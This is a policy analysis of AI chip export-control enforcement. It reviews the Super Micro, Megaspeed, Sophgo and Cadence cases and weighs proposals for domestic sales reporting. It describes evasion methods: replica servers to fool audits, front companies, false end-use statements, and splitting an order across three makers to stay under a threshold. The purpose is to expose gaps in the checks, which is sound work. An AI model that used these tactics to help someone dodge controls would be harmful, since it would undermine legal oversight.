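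The defendants have admitted only part of this. In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which told reporters that it has a "robust compliance program" and is cooperating, according to KION.

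Super Micro's compliance staff checked on the buyer, but prosecutors allege that the men prepared for such visits by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers and moving serial-number labels onto them. Fortune (2026) adds that they allegedly reused the replicas for a Commerce Department audit, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. The government's audit therefore had the same weakness as the seller's inspection and added little protection. An inspector who switched on a random sample of the servers and read the processors' identifiers through software would have had a much better chance of detecting the replicas.

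The size of the purchases was also a warning sign. Fortune reports that the buyer was already Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, accounting for $99.7 million of its revenue, and it allegedly went on to buy many times that amount. An eight-GPU server costs $300,000 to $480,000, so $2.5 billion buys between 5,000 and 8,000 of them, which need at least 50 megawatts of power. The seller could have asked which data center had that much power to spare. Auditors who find expensive servers in a warehouse should also ask why they are not in use.

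The post-delivery inspection failed, but the larger problem may have been inside the company. The defendants allegedly discussed how to hide the scheme from the compliance team, and a compliance officer can't easily investigate a founder. Fortune also notes that the case resembles an export violation involving Iran about 20 years earlier.

### Smaller cases and a different kind of charge

The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, said 17 defendants had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The allegations involve billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

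In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destination. In a Florida case, the department accuses four people of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs between September 2023 and November 2025. They allegedly used a Tampa company as a front. It had "Realtor" in its name but had never sold any real estate. A seller checking for BIS's standard red flags should have asked why such a company wanted data center GPUs.

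Singapore prosecutes people for lying to suppliers, although it does not enforce other countries' export controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports that four people and four companies have been charged since February 2025 with offenses that include fraud in server purchases. When the first charges came, press reports valued the servers at about $390 million. The Singapore Police Force (2026) announced further fraud and money laundering charges in July 2026. None of these announcements reports a conviction. The case began with a tip-off, according to a minister's press conference published by the Ministry of Home Affairs.

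An end-use statement is also useful because a false one may be a crime in the buyer's own country, punishable by up to 20 years in prison in Singapore. That helps only if someone in the buyer's country signs the statement and stays where the police there can arrest them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company spun off from the Chinese gaming business 7Road. It reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). US authorities suspect that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and neither the United States nor Singapore has announced charges against it.

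The official accounts agree on the main dates. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents checked Megaspeed in person on June 24, 2025. Singapore had opened an inquiry that February into servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, contrary to the buyers' declarations.

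Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed doesn't seem to have kept its chips from reaching the company. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report based on Malaysian trade records. The records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the ban. Even if each chip had only the TPP of the older B200, together they would have about 630 million TPP, more than 50 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The chips may have come from a server maker or from an earlier order, since a manufacturer's ban doesn't automatically stop companies that already hold its products from selling them.

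Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials that its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had. This is the clearest failure in the case, because it doesn't depend on whether any chips reached China. A seller can't tell whether chips are missing if it doesn't know how many the customer has.

Nvidia's inspections are also in dispute. In November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. A month later, it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware. Nvidia told the US government it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

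Megaspeed's ownership was another warning sign. The reporters Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, looked for the Singaporean businessman behind the company but could not establish where he was. They visited the address of another company he owned and found a co-working space, where the receptionist had no record of that company. A seller with billions of dollars at stake could have made the same visit.

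On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. One of the other six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that the subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips.

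When BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, it left out a footnote that it often uses to extend such listings to foreign-made products. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, therefore questioned whether the listing blocks AI chip sales at all, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS replied that other rules already cover advanced chips made abroad. BIS is probably right about the chips, because the foreign direct product rules apply so widely, but the missing footnote may matter for less advanced parts.

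Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his country's investigation would continue, as AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports. Police had concluded in February that they lacked enough evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role and barred her from re-entering Singapore. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) links the lack of evidence to the limited information Singapore received from the United States and elsewhere. Singapore says Super Micro's cooperation was limited. Police can use sales records to establish whether a customer declared its purchases truthfully, but they may be unable to make a foreign seller hand over those records.

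### When the seller is close to the customer

On November 12, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to a relationship with the same former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, after President Trump intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that the joint statement on the investigation did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing, and the relationship alone doesn't show that Megaspeed got easier treatment. Still, employees who might have to refuse a customer need to know that their chief executive has no personal tie to it. If the chief executive does have a tie, the decision should go to someone who doesn't report to the chief executive, such as a committee of outside directors.

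Nvidia's contacts with the investigators raise a separate problem. In August 2025, its general counsel emailed the BIS agents on the Megaspeed case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given him permission to contact them (Stanciuc 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, citing the *New York Times*). The agents declined to meet him, and Kessler told them to follow the rules. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

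The two departments give a simpler account of the change, saying that the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June check. Senior Democrats on two House committees asked the Commerce Department to provide records on the matter by December 1. A seller can have good reasons to talk to investigators about a customer, but the investigators may also need to ask what the seller knew. A seller under such scrutiny shouldn't be the government's main source on whether the hardware is in place.

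### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

The largest known case by number of chips involved the foundry TSMC. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. US rules had stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die, and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

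The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. Lennart Heim, co-author of the 2023 proposal for cloud customer checks, estimated nearly 3 million. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion penalty implies sales of at least $500 million. These figures come from estimates and press reports. TSMC has said that it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

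TSMC failed to find out whom the product was for. Sophgo was a real company with real products, so a check of its registration would have found little. The design was a better clue. Heim argued that TSMC should not have been making a die for AI work for any company headquartered in China, given the risk that it would go to Huawei. TSMC had also made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before 2020, so its engineers arguably had an earlier design to compare with Sophgo's. Instead, an outside firm found the match in a product it could buy and open. A few months later, BIS began presuming that advanced chips from a foundry are controlled.

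### Cadence and the customer with two names

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. This case is the most firmly established of the four main ones because Cadence admitted the facts in its plea agreement.

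Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to China's National University of Defense Technology after BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 over its work on supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons research. The sales went to the university under another name, Central South CAD Center. BIS counted 56 exports worth about $45 million between 2015 and 2020. Some employees knew that both names belonged to the same customer. A few months after the listing, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the center's name in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters.

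Cadence also installed hardware on the university's campus. The standard red flags concern facts that a seller might overlook, but here the sales staff knew who the customer was and kept it from the compliance staff. The compliance staff could have searched for the names in Chinese and compared the delivery address with the university's. The investigation became known through a BIS subpoena in February 2021, almost six years after that email. This is probably the most instructive case for makers of specialized systems, because a seller that installs a machine knows where it is. But that knowledge helps only if the installers report what they see to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the sale.

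### How many chips have got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The most cited estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. They used their own judgment to derive the range, largely from press accounts and other indirect evidence, and it is wide because that evidence is weak.

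The following month, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. It found racks of eight B200s selling for about $489,000. If that price were typical, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 GPUs, or some 65,000 a year at the same pace. The estimate is a minimum because the newspaper could count only the sales it had evidence for.

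The Super Micro indictment alleges that one network sent $510 million worth of servers to China in spring 2025. At the server prices used above, those servers held roughly 9,000 to 14,000 GPUs. The network would have moved about as many GPUs in a few weeks as the low end of the think tank's range for all of 2024, which makes a 2025 total near that low end hard to believe. In December 2025, Nvidia was still calling reports of such schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo.

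None of these figures includes the dies TSMC made for Sophgo. An Ascend 910B does about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as an H200, so 2 to 3 million dies would equal roughly 650,000 to 1 million H200s if every one became a working processor. Many will have failed in packaging, but even if only half worked, TSMC's misjudgment of this customer probably gave Huawei more computing power than smugglers brought into China in a typical year.

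### Why the incentives point the wrong way

In all four cases the seller had something to gain by accepting the customer's story. On the invented order of eight systems, priced at $24 million, the seller's gross profit would be between $7 million and $10 million at the ratio of cost to price that Cerebras reported for hardware in early 2026. The maximum civil fine is $48 million. A seller that cared only about money, and expected the maximum fine whenever it was caught, would expect to make money on the sale if the chance of being caught was below about one in seven at the lower profit, or one in five at the higher.

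This crude calculation leaves out prison, legal costs and the possibility that BIS will bar the company from exporting, which would ruin most makers. But it also assumes the maximum fine and doesn't account for the delay of years between a sale and a fine, which the company usually pays rather than the salesperson who earned the commission.

Delay weakens the threat further. The table gives the dates for the four cases, including two in which the allegations remain unproved.

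| Case | When the conduct began | When it came to light | Main consequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 2015 | BIS subpoena, February 2021 | Penalties of more than $140 million, agreed in July 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | About October 2023, according to prosecutors | Charges in March 2026 | One guilty plea, October 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Not established | Commerce inquiry in 2024; check in June 2025 | Entity List, November 2026 |
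| Sophgo | Not established | Teardown of a Huawei processor, 2024 | Entity List, January 2025 |

Cadence's penalty was about three times the value of the sales, but it came a decade after the first of them. Sophgo's listing took only months. The delay over Megaspeed was partly political. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for not listing the company, while Trump said the Commerce Secretary was being careful not to upset China. During the 17 months after the BIS visit, a seller that screened Megaspeed only against the government's lists would have found no match.

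Some sellers are under more pressure than others to accept a large customer. Megaspeed's reported $4.8 billion over two years was a small part of Nvidia's revenue, so Nvidia could afford to lose it. Cerebras depends so heavily on its largest customer that refusing it could threaten the company. Nothing suggests that Cerebras has ignored a warning sign, but a small maker has a stronger motive to do so and fewer people to object, which is a reason for outside review of its largest accounts.

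Intermediaries make it easier for a seller to go ahead with a doubtful sale, because they give everyone involved a plausible story. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case looked like a growing cloud business, and Sophgo was an established chip designer. An honest seller would have had to doubt a good customer, usually on no more evidence than an odd address or an unexplained jump in orders.

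### What the checks have stopped

Court records are a biased sample, since they omit buyers who give up at the questionnaire. They do show investigators stopping shipments and seizing hardware, but it isn't clear that a seller's screening contributed. In the Florida case, prosecutors say the group exported 400 A100 GPUs in its first two shipments. Law enforcement disrupted the next two, which would have included ten supercomputers with H100 GPUs and 50 separate H200s. In the Texas case, authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

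Prices provide better evidence of deterrence. The $489,000 that the *Financial Times* found for a rack of eight B200s was about 50 percent above the usual US price. Buyers in China would not pay so much more if they could order from a server maker, so the controls evidently raise their expenses and delay them, though part of the premium may also reflect general scarcity. A well-funded AI company can still afford a 50 percent premium, which gives smugglers a generous margin.

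Sellers could supply the missing evidence by reporting how many orders they refuse and why. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury, but the EAR impose no similar general duty on chip sellers that turn buyers away. A refused buyer can take the same documents to another seller, which won't know about the refusal. Shared reports would probably have helped most with Megaspeed, which bought from several suppliers.

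### Specialized accelerators

The smuggling cases described here involve Nvidia GPUs, not Cerebras systems or Groq racks. The Sophgo case is a partial exception because it involved Huawei's Ascend, which is a specialized accelerator. But Huawei had designed that processor and needed a manufacturer for it, not another company's finished machine.

Low volume could explain most of the difference. The think tank's median estimate of GPUs diverted in 2024 is about 3.5 percent of the 4 million Hopper GPUs that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. If buyers diverted Cerebras systems at the same rate, they would have diverted about 12 of the roughly 340 that the company recently sold, possibly in only one or two orders. Investigators miss many GPU cases, so they could easily miss those. The expected number is below 12 because a few closely watched customers bought most of the systems.

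Low resale value probably helps too. A buyer in China would lose the maker's support, and developers there have written much of their software for Nvidia's chips. This protects cards less than it protects wafer-scale systems, because a card fits into an ordinary server and passes through distributors much as a GPU does.

These cases weaken the argument that makers see more of their customers. Cadence employees had been on the university's campus, but the trouble was what employees did with their knowledge. Super Micro sent auditors to its buyer, but employees allegedly acted to mislead them. A maker of wafer-scale systems does have one practical advantage, because a convincing replica of a running 23-kilowatt machine would be much harder to build than an empty server case. The maker's engineers would also notice quickly if the machine didn't work.

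The most worrying explanation is less scrutiny, because diversion may be happening undetected. Reporters and investigators search trade records and Chinese resale sites for Nvidia part numbers, and few of them would recognize a less common accelerator. If low sales or a lack of scrutiny has kept cases out of sight, some should begin to appear as makers sell more systems. If low resale value and the machines' visibility prevent diversion, it should stay rare even when there are thousands of machines, except among the makers that sell cards.

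## Whether sellers should also screen domestic buyers

One reason to check American buyers is that they may divert GPUs abroad. In the Florida smuggling case, the alleged front was a Tampa company, so whoever sold it the GPUs was probably making a domestic sale. Supporters of cloud screening also want the government to know who is training powerful models, and that requires checking domestic buyers because many of the developers that can afford to train them are American companies with American data centers.

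### What a US maker has to check now

A US maker has to check very little when it sells to a US company for a US site. The license requirements in the Export Administration Regulations don't apply to a sale from California to Texas, because nothing leaves the country. The November 2026 rule doesn't seem to change this. One passage by the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions data centers "wherever located", but the license requirement still depends on an export, a re-export or a foreign transfer.

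Sellers still have a few duties when the buyer is domestic. A company may not sell an item when it knows that someone is about to export it illegally, so the seller can't ignore a Texas buyer's request to label the crates for Hong Kong. Treasury sanctions also apply inside the United States, so it is worth checking the sanctions list before any sale. And a business that receives more than $10,000 in cash has to report it to the government, though this rule doesn't cover bank transfers, even one of $24 million for eight AI systems.

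The headquarters test applies only outside the United States, so a ByteDance subsidiary could apparently buy advanced chips for a data center in Virginia without a license. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a bill that would bring some foreign remote access to US-hosted computing power under export controls. The bill would mean more customer checks for companies that rent out machines, but apparently not for those that sell them.

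The government learns almost nothing from an ordinary domestic sale. An exporter normally files shipment details that BIS can search later, but no equivalent filing exists for a shipment from California to Texas. The government may get a total, because the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register limits a maker's shipments to China based on what it has shipped to US customers "for end use in the United States". A maker planning to send 100 units to China has to count at least 200 at home. It needs some idea of where its American customers install them, since a system that Microsoft buys in Washington State and runs in Abu Dhabi shouldn't count, but the limit doesn't depend on who those customers are.

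Some lawmakers have wanted to help domestic buyers rather than screen them. The US Senate's bipartisan *GAIN AI Act of 2025* would require companies seeking licenses to export advanced chips to countries of concern to certify that US persons have priority in buying those chips.

### The reporting requirement of 2023

The United States briefly tried to learn who owned the largest computing clusters. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster. Owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order did not require the companies that sold them the machines to report anything.

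BIS proposed the details in the Federal Register (2024). The rules would cover a cluster if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, without sparsity, and if network links faster than 300 gigabits per second joined its machines. The links could be indirect, so if machine A connected to B and B to C, all three would belong to the same cluster. Every quarter, owners would notify BIS of anything they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and owners would have 30 days to answer. An owner with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

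The proposal covered companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It would have applied to an American company's cluster in Norway and to a cluster in Virginia belonging to a Chinese company's US subsidiary. It therefore covered buyers that the headquarters test leaves out because of their ownership.

The threshold was very high, though. At 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations per second equals 1.6 billion TPP, or about 101,000 H200s. The proposal didn't specify a bit length, and at 8 bits about 50,500 would be enough, because an H200 does twice as many operations. By the dense estimate, a buyer would have needed about 6,300 of Cerebras's CS-3s, many times the roughly 340 the company had recently sold. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms.

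Oddly, the draft's list of topics that BIS's questions had to address also left out the location and size of the cluster, which the executive order specifically required. All the listed topics concerned models or general risks to national security, although BIS could have added location and size.

BIS sent a mandatory survey to known model developers in January 2024 but had not finished the rule by January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that was the basis for the cluster requirement.

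### Proposals for registries and sales reports

The closest thing to a screening duty on domestic sellers was a proposal in Congress. In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed that companies selling or renting out large amounts of AI hardware vet their customers and report large purchases. That December, they and a fifth senator introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill would have created a Commerce Department office to oversee risks from powerful models, and it included a section on oversight of chips and rented computing power. AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, lists it as defunct.

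The bill defined hardware by its export classification, which was sensible because makers already have to classify what they export. It listed 3A090 and 3A001 for chips, and 4A090 and 4A003 for computers. But it left out the .z paragraphs of encryption entries such as 5A002 and 5A992, which, according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule includes. A maker could therefore have argued that the bill didn't cover many of its servers.

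A chip registry would go further than a report on each large sale. In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis considers a rule under which makers register every high-end chip and owners report each later transfer to BIS. The group expects this to reduce smuggling, because the government could trace a chip found in the wrong place to its last registered owner. The government could also see how much computing power the main organizations had. The group recognizes that a registry would make it easier to limit computing power later, which is a large part of why some people want one and others don't.

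Convergence Analysis thought registration would be easy to enforce because only two or three companies would need to comply. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market, and most other designers sold cloud access rather than chips. Cerebras was an exception, getting 73 percent of its 2024 revenue from hardware. Starting with the two largest vendors would still cover nearly all the chips on sale but leave out every independent maker of specialized accelerators.

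*OHGOOD*, short for the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, proposes a dedicated body to keep the register of who owns AI chips. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) reports a more modest proposal from other researchers, that companies notify BIS when they export advanced AI chips. In a case like the Florida one, the first notice would be due when the smuggler shipped the GPUs abroad, and a smuggler is unlikely to send it.

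### How a domestic duty could work

A law would first have to define the seller. The simplest definition is whoever supplies the system to the company that will run it, whether that is the maker, a distributor or a server manufacturer. Broadcom would then report the TPU racks it sells to Anthropic, and Google would report any it sells directly. A maker that supplies a distributor would report the distributor, which would report the final buyer. Long leases should also count as sales, or sellers could avoid reporting by leasing systems instead.

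The next choice is how much computing power triggers the duty. The order's other threshold is a useful guide. Developers would have had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how long each amount of hardware would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent of peak speed.

| Computing power | H200s | CS-3s, dense estimate | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
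|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP, the November 2026 threshold | 760 | 48 | 10.6 years |
| 100,000,000 TPP | 6,300 | 395 | 15 months |
| 254,000,000 TPP | 16,000 | 1,000 | 6 months |
| 1,600,000,000 TPP, the 2024 proposal | 101,000 | 6,300 | 29 days |

A developer could train a reportable model in six months with less than a sixth of the hardware that would have made its cluster reportable. That gap was acceptable under the executive order because the developer had to report the training run anyway. A seller can't report a training run, so its screening threshold has to be lower than the order's cluster threshold. It has to be lower still because large buyers order in installments.

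Two thresholds would probably work better than one. For example, sellers could report any customer whose purchases from them reach 1,000,000 TPP (about 63 H200s or four CS-3s) within 12 months. BIS could then add up the reports and look more closely at any buyer whose total passes 100,000,000 TPP. Most reports would need no action, and sellers wouldn't have to judge whether a customer is dangerous. These numbers are illustrative, and Congress or BIS would have to revise them as chips improve.

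Each report could list just the buyer's legal name and ultimate parent, the product and its dense TPP, the quantity, the serial numbers, the delivery address, and whether the buyer will rent out capacity. A maker that installs its own systems already has nearly all of this information, apart from the ownership details.

BIS is the obvious agency to receive information about domestic buyers because it understands the classifications and could compare domestic purchases with exports. However, its poor record of following up on checks in China is a reason to doubt that choice. A separate office would keep records of Americans' purchases away from an enforcement agency, but it would take longer to notice that a domestic buyer was also an exporter.

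Finally, a law has to settle whether anyone can stop the sale. Sellers can already turn down most customers for commercial reasons. If the government could veto an American company's purchase for its own building, it would need standards for refusal and a right of appeal, and it would in effect be licensing the ownership of computers. A compromise would be to give BIS advance notice of the largest orders. Since these usually take months to fill, BIS could ask questions before delivery and use existing sanctions or export law if the answers pointed to a violation, but it could not block a lawful order.

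### An order split among three makers

The rule requires a seller to investigate any customer that buys more than 100,000,000 TPP from it within a year. A US company that wants 120,000,000 TPP for sites in the United States, and would prefer not to attract attention, could split the purchase into three orders so that no single seller supplies more than 100,000,000 TPP within a year.

| Seller | Order | TPP per unit | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
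|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A, in January | 20 complete systems | 2,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 40% |
| Maker B, in May | 160 inference racks | 250,000 | 40,000,000 | 40% |
| Maker C, in October | 2,500 accelerator cards | 16,000 | 40,000,000 | 40% |
| All three | | | 120,000,000 | 120% |

Each maker sees only its own sales to the buyer, which are less than half the threshold. None has a right to see the others' contracts, and competitors that shared details of their customers' orders could face antitrust action. Maker A's engineers might notice Maker B's racks in the same building, but the buyer can put each maker's racks in a separate building. The makers could ask the buyer what else it has bought, but this buyer can lie and say it has bought nothing.

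If the three makers instead report their sales to BIS, it can see the total once it has all three reports. With quarterly reports due two weeks after the quarter ends, a delivery in October would show up by mid-January. The buyer could hide the total by ordering through three subsidiaries, so every report also has to name the ultimate parent. Tracing the parent of a US company isn't always easy. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped requiring US companies to report their owners to the federal government, and many states don't collect this information.

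Drug regulation offers a precedent for adding up sales in this way. Manufacturers and distributors of certain controlled drugs report their transactions to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and since 2018 the DEA has had to show distributors how many other suppliers a pharmacy has and how many opioids it receives in total. BIS could similarly tell a chip seller, without naming the other makers, that its customer had passed the threshold. However, the DEA held sales data for years while enormous quantities of opioids went to a small number of pharmacies, so collecting the data may not be enough.

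TPP overstates what this buyer can do with its purchases. Machines of three different designs would be very hard to combine for training one model, so the largest training cluster it could easily build has 40,000,000 TPP. It could still use all the machines to serve a model to users, since each group can run its own copy. A buyer that got the same product from three distributors would be more worrying for training, but the maker may be able to spot the total from serial numbers and support requests if the distributors name their customers.

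### Objections and replies

Small makers would have to pay for compliance staff. BIS expected its 2024 proposal to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 companies. A maker like Cerebras would have little to report, since it sold fewer than 40 systems a quarter on average, mostly to a few customers. Companies that sell cards through distributors would have a heavier burden. The 1,000,000 TPP floor would exempt their smallest sales, but they would still need to add up each customer's orders over the year.

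The risk to trade secrets is a stronger objection. A purchase record can reveal a developer's plans months before it announces them, and BIS called the information in its own proposal "extremely sensitive". Under the 2024 proposal, the Defense Production Act would have barred BIS from disclosing the reports unless the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defense. That rule would not stop hackers, and a database of every large AI cluster's address would be an attractive target. Leaving the serial numbers with the sellers until BIS asks for them would reduce what hackers could steal.

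Civil-liberties objections rest on the fact that most of these buyers would be under no suspicion. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 reflects this view. It restricts the state's power to limit private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes, though it doesn't bind the federal government. A floor of 1,000,000 TPP would exclude nearly all individuals, because reaching it takes 63 H200s, which come in eight servers that cost at least $2.4 million. But a fixed floor covers smaller buyers as chips improve. Reaching it takes only 28 B200s, which come in four servers. A law could require Congress to renew the threshold every few years, rather than leave it to an agency that would want to collect more data.

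Screening domestic customers could also lead to discrimination. A nervous salesperson might turn away an American startup because its founder was born in China, and federal civil-rights law forbids refusing a contract because of race. This risk is a good reason to let sellers report facts and leave the judgment to the government.

The idea's main weakness is legal authority. BIS's export powers don't cover a sale between two US companies for domestic use. For the 2024 proposal, BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information to assess whether industry can support the national defense. BIS reasoned that the armed forces would depend on advanced models, so it needed to know which companies could build them and whether the models were safe and secure. That argument supports a survey of 15 large companies fairly well, but it is harder to apply to a permanent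 record of every buyer of four CS-3s, and it gives no obvious basis for blocking a sale. Supporters of a seller duty would do better to ask Congress for a new law.

Another objection is to using computing power as a measure of risk at all. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds in BIS's plan in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. A common version of the argument is that better methods keep reducing the computing power a given ability requires, and that a large cluster may be used for something as harmless as recommending videos. Even *OHGOOD* concedes that registering chips does little about an individual who fine-tunes an existing model for catastrophic misuse. The reply is that a sales report only has to identify the few organizations whose plans are worth asking about, not measure danger.

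US makers might also fear losing customers to foreign companies with no such duty. That risk is smaller under a domestic rule than under export controls, because Congress can apply the same duty to anyone who delivers a system to a US site, including an importer of Korean or British hardware. The rule would not affect customers abroad. An American buyer could avoid the report by putting its machines overseas and buying them from a foreign maker, but few would accept the delay and expense. A domestic duty also avoids the resistance that Convergence Analysis expected from allied governments to a registry that tracked transfers worldwide.

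### Do buyers train models on these machines?

Some developers train frontier models on specialized accelerators. Google has trained its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic has used TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Google and Amazon mostly rent out these chips through their cloud businesses or use them themselves.

Independent makers' systems appear to be used mainly for inference. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is for inference capacity, and Groq's systems are poorly suited to training. Developers have trained complete models on Cerebras systems, including Jais, an Arabic and English model that Cerebras developed with G42 and MBZUAI in 2023. Jais had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 395 billion tokens (pieces of words). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/3,200 of the order's threshold for a training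 run. Jais is an old example, but there seems to be no public record of a leading developer training its main model on hardware from Cerebras, Groq, SambaNova or Tenstorrent.

Exempting inference hardware on these grounds would be a mistake. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, so a developer could do it on a Groq system and use GPUs for the adjustments. BIS's 2024 proposal counted reinforcement learning from human feedback as training, but its cluster threshold applied to machines' performance "for AI training", and it's unclear whether a rack used only to write the answers would have counted.

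Before delivery, a seller can make a reasonable guess about whether a buyer will use the hardware for training or inference. Training needs fast links between machines and a lot of storage for data and saved copies of the model, while an inference fleet can consist of many separate groups of machines. A buyer that plans to run an inference service should also be able to say how many users it expects. If it has 200,000 users and orders enough hardware for 50 million, the seller can ask what the rest is for. The buyer may say it is for growth, which the seller can't easily check. Since a CS-3 buyer can switch to training later without telling anyone, a report should record the stated use but not depend on it.

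### What sales reports would miss

The largest gap is companies that design chips for their own use. When Google installs a TPU in its own data center, no one sells a complete system. A law could require the designer to report its own installations, or require the manufacturer to report chip deliveries, much as foundries already report on some designers. The first option is simpler, but it places the duty on owners rather than sellers, as the 2023 order did.

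Screening new sales would also miss hardware already in use. US data centers hold a large share of the GPUs Nvidia has sold, and a buyer could acquire used ones from a company that doesn't normally sell hardware and doesn't know about the duty to screen. To cover this hardware, the government would need a one-time count of existing large clusters, followed by reports from owners when they resell.

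Leased systems are harder to count than to cover in the law. If Cerebras and AWS both reported the systems Cerebras is to lease to AWS, BIS could count them twice, so the report needs to separate ownership from use. Location checks wouldn't fill in the missing records either, because a 2025 U.S. House text would require them only for chips exported or transferred abroad. A maker might build the feature into all its chips, but it would have no duty to check the domestic ones.

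The table compares what the government could learn from sellers, cloud providers and the owners of clusters.

| | Hardware seller | Cloud provider | Owner of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of computing power | What the customer bought from this seller | What the customer rents from this provider | Everything it owns |
| Timing | Months before the machines run, if sellers report signed orders | When the customer reserves capacity or starts using it | Six months ahead, under the 2024 proposal |
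| Training or inference | The stated purpose, plus clues from the network and storage | The pattern of use, and sometimes the model | Full knowledge, if it answers honestly |
| Changes after the first report | Repeat orders and some repairs | Measured continuously | Every quarter, under the 2024 proposal |
| Main reason to leave something out | Keeping the customer | Keeping the customer | Avoiding attention |

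Sellers can learn of a large project earlier than cloud providers can. Someone building a cluster has to order hardware well before using it, whereas a cloud provider may first notice a project when the customer reserves machines. Sales reports would also help show how much hardware a developer has in total if it both owns and rents, because a cloud provider sees only the rented part.

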